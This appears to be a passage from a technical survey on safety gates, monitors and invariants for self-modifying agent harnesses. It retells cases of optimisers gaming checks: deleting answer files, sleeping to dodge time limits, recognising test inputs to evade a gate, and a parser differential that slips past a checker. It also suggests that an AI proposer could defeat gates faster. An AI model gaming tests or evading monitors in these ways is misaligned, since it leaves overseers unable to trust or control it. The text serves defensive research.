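Where the safety text has to remain editable, a gate can test how the candidate would behave if one safeguard failed. The gate built by So and colleagues removes each safeguard in turn and accepts the candidate only if misuse stays at or below 5 per cent every time. A candidate with only one sufficient safeguard fails this test, because removing that safeguard exposes the harm.

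In AppWorld, all six loops with this gate stayed protected. Their final harnesses misused credentials in 4 per cent of runs under Qwen3-30B, compared with 21 per cent for the gate that did a similar amount of testing on the intact candidate. In the three-step operations service, the gate also kept every loop protected, but it retained three safeguards that reduced task success to 35 points below the level with the simplest gate.

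The test is noisy with a practical number of runs. Each removal got 30 runs, and the gate allowed one misuse, so a harness with a true misuse rate of 10 per cent would pass 18 per cent of the time. Stronger guarantees also need more tests. Checking that a harness survives the loss of any two safeguards means removing every pair, and there are 6 pairs with four safeguards and 45 with ten.

This gate counts safeguards but does little to check their wording. In all three of its free-form loops, it accepted a weaker version of the credential match. A gate can instead compare the edited safeguard's behaviour with a reference, but masking defeats this check too if it covers only the whole harness. Calculations by So and colleagues suggest that such a gate would keep misuse low under DeepSeek for 64 rounds but reduce the margin to 1, with an expected misuse rate of 34 per cent under Qwen3-30B.

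Testing each safeguard alone is more revealing. When So and colleagues tested rewritten safeguards from the free-form loops this way, the rewrites allowed 19 percentage points more misuse than the originals. A gate could run this check on every edit to a safeguard's wording, and the removal test on every edit that might delete a safeguard.

### Harmless edits that are harmful together

Suppose a harness lets members of an authorised group use any bank account on a list. One edit adds Bob to the group while the list is empty. Another adds an account to the list while Bob is not in the group. Each edit is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They looked for such combinations in edits that no attacker had designed.

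They used published methods to produce edits to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. For each pair of edits to different components, they ran the agent on the same request with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the first three versions were safe, both single edits preserved the agent's usefulness, and the version with both edits broke a safety rule. They also tested sets of three edits in which each edit alone and each pair was acceptable. Their third collection of tasks, Agent-SafetyBench, had too few suitable sets of three.

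| Tasks | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The percentages don't measure how often deployed agents fail this way. All the AgentDojo requests were variants of one refund calculation, with one edit to a tool, one to the memory and nine to the prompt, so the 22 failures overlap heavily. But the sets of three show that testing every pair would not be enough.

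Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and tools each have 10 entries, there are 1,300 ways to combine one entry from each of two or three components. With 100 entries each, there are more than a million, and each new entry adds another 10,200.

An invariant avoids this problem because its proof also covers versions that already contain the other edit. The proof of "No unauthorised person can use an account" fails straight away, because adding Bob violates the property in any version whose list already contains an account he must not use. Edits to prose are still as hard to cover as the hint.

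The designer can also change the notation, as in the earlier example of the shell and the browser. The language could replace separate edits to a group and a list with one edit that gives a named person access to a named account. With 10 people and 10 accounts, someone has to decide which of the 100 pairs to allow, and the harness can refuse the rest. As before, someone first has to notice the dangerous combination.

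Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor for unanticipated combinations of entries. After each edit, a program lists existing entries that might interact with the new one, and a language model removes the implausible candidates. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which entries are in use. When every entry in a suspect combination is in use, the monitor checks the agent's next action before allowing it.

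The monitor reduced failures from 22 to 2 on AgentDojo, from 2 to 0 on Agent-SafetyBench and from 19 to 1 on Agent Security Bench. It checked 20 to 34 per cent of actions. Checking every action left only one failure in total, but on AgentDojo it added 104 seconds to each task, compared with 33 for the monitor. The monitor cannot respond to a combination missing from its list, and it relies on a separate checker to recognise an unsafe action. It contains the dangerous combination but does not remove it from the harness.

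### Permitted operations with unforeseen uses

A designer may understand an operation perfectly and still overlook one of its uses. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, of evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures that surprised the researchers who had set up the search. Because the accounts were selected, they show what can happen but not how often it does.

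Three accounts concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by genetic programming. In one, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the scorer then gave perfect marks to that program and its rivals. In the third, researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

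An edit language could have prevented two of these outcomes by leaving out the operations for deleting files and sleeping. But no useful language for sorting programs can exclude the empty list, which is the correct output when the input is empty. A better specification would fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

Removing an operation doesn't necessarily remove the ability it provided. In one experiment, researchers disabled the command that opened and closed a robot arm's gripper, expecting the arm to push a small box around but not grasp it. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the fingers apart, and the gripper then held it firmly. In a simulator, a fault disabled another arm's main motor, but the arm still reached its target by whipping its elbow round until the whole robot turned. Similarly, a pure function in TACIT can still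 leak a secret through its running time.

A gate that tests for a forbidden result also favours changes that avoid the result only during the test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and to stop copying themselves when given those inputs.

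Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs responded by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors. The mutations were random, so selection alone defeated the first two tests. A proposer that can read and reason about a gate might need far fewer attempts.

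According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers eventually fixed the GenProg cases by improving the scoring or banning certain behaviours. But each fix came after researchers had seen the unwanted behaviour, which is acceptable for a sorting program in a laboratory and much less so for an agent with access to bank accounts. This is a reason to combine a restricted language with a sandbox.

### When the checker and the running system disagree

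In another case in the collection, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two frequencies apart. He switched off the elements that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. It relied on an electromagnetic influence between elements that were not wired together, which an inspector who checked only the wiring diagram would have missed.

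Software has the same problem whenever one program checks a text and another acts on it. Suppose the four-settings agent submits a settings file that gives the number of retries twice, first as 3 and then as 50. The checker reads the first value and approves the file, because 3 is within the limit of 5. The harness reads the last value and allows 50 retries. Write $L_c$ for the edit language as the checker interprets it and $L_r$ for the language as the harness runs it. The designer has proved that

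$$L_c \cap U = \varnothing, \quad\text{but safety requires}\quad L_r \cap U = \varnothing.$$

Language-theoretic security treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language, so that designers can state exactly what to accept and reject everything else. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that a monitor can give false confidence if it interprets data differently from the system behind it. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, calls this difference a parser differential.

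Their advice applies directly to an edit language. The designer should write an explicit grammar, keep it as simple as the task allows, and reject any text that does not fit before other code uses any part of it. The checker and the harness should use the same parser. It is safest to run the parser once and pass the resulting program tree to both, so that the harness never reads the original text. Momot and colleagues estimate that these principles would have prevented 35 of 47 security flaws reported over 18 months in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, though they already knew the flaws when they made this estimate.

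If two parsers are unavoidable, a simple language makes it possible to compare them. Sassaman and colleagues explain that an algorithm can decide whether two grammars are equivalent, meaning that they describe the same language, if both are regular or deterministic context-free. Deterministic context-free grammars allow nesting but never require a parser to guess. No algorithm can decide whether two grammars are equivalent for all context-free grammars. *Certified Splitting* (2026) covers the first step of parsing, which divides text into tokens. Given two regular sets of tokens, its method either proves that they always divide text the same way or produces a text that they divide differently.

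A self-modifying agent may also try to extend the language itself. *CBCL* (2026) describes a message language that agents can extend while running, but only within limits of this kind. Messages can then still be checked by their form, though each new expression still needs a safe meaning.

Two programs can parse the same text into the same syntax tree and still interpret it differently, as when a proof assumes that `half` rounds down and the harness rounds up. For a prompt, the interpreter is the language model. If a gate tests a harness with DeepSeek and an operator then runs it with Qwen3-30B, the same text has two interpreters, and a shared parser cannot make them interpret it the same way.

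### Checking again after something changes

The remaining remedy is to repeat the checks whenever the interpreter, the agent or its surroundings change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* argues that accepting an update is safe only if someone also rechecks the assumptions behind the existing safeguards. For example, a monitor designed for a slow robot arm may react too late once an update makes the arm faster. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes running the same invariant checks at every release and recording whether the original invariants still hold. It proves its central safety properties for a model of the system, which may not match the running code.

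When the language model changes, the most useful check is to repeat the removal tests with the new model. In one variation, So and colleagues also ran those tests with Qwen3-30B while DeepSeek did the agent's work. The gate then accepted no deletions, so the harness stayed safe under both models but did not get simpler.

An unsafe version can stay in use because it passed old tests, even when a safe one is available. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models make permission-checking programs more efficient. One improved program stored a permission and checked it again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. It passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, which someone else could revoke without changing that number, so the program kept acting after it had lost permission.

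In 22 of 48 searches, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because it ranked programs by their old scores, even though its archive contained a correct one. When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores under the new rules, all 48 searches ended with a program that was correct on the main tests. Three of those programs still acted without permission in a separate set of tests, so repeating the main tests did not make up for what they failed to cover.

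Detecting a failure doesn't stop it either. The usual loop keeps the current version $A_t$ when the gate rejects a proposal, which is safe only if $A_t$ still passes. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program let the failure continue every time, while restoring the initial program, which was still correct, always ended it. After a change in the rules, the initial program may fail too, so Zhang and colleagues recommend testing any earlier version before restoring it and pausing the agent if none passes. In their main experiment, searches that used this kind of rollback ended with fully correct programs and still saved more than 43 per cent of the running cost, excluding the tests.
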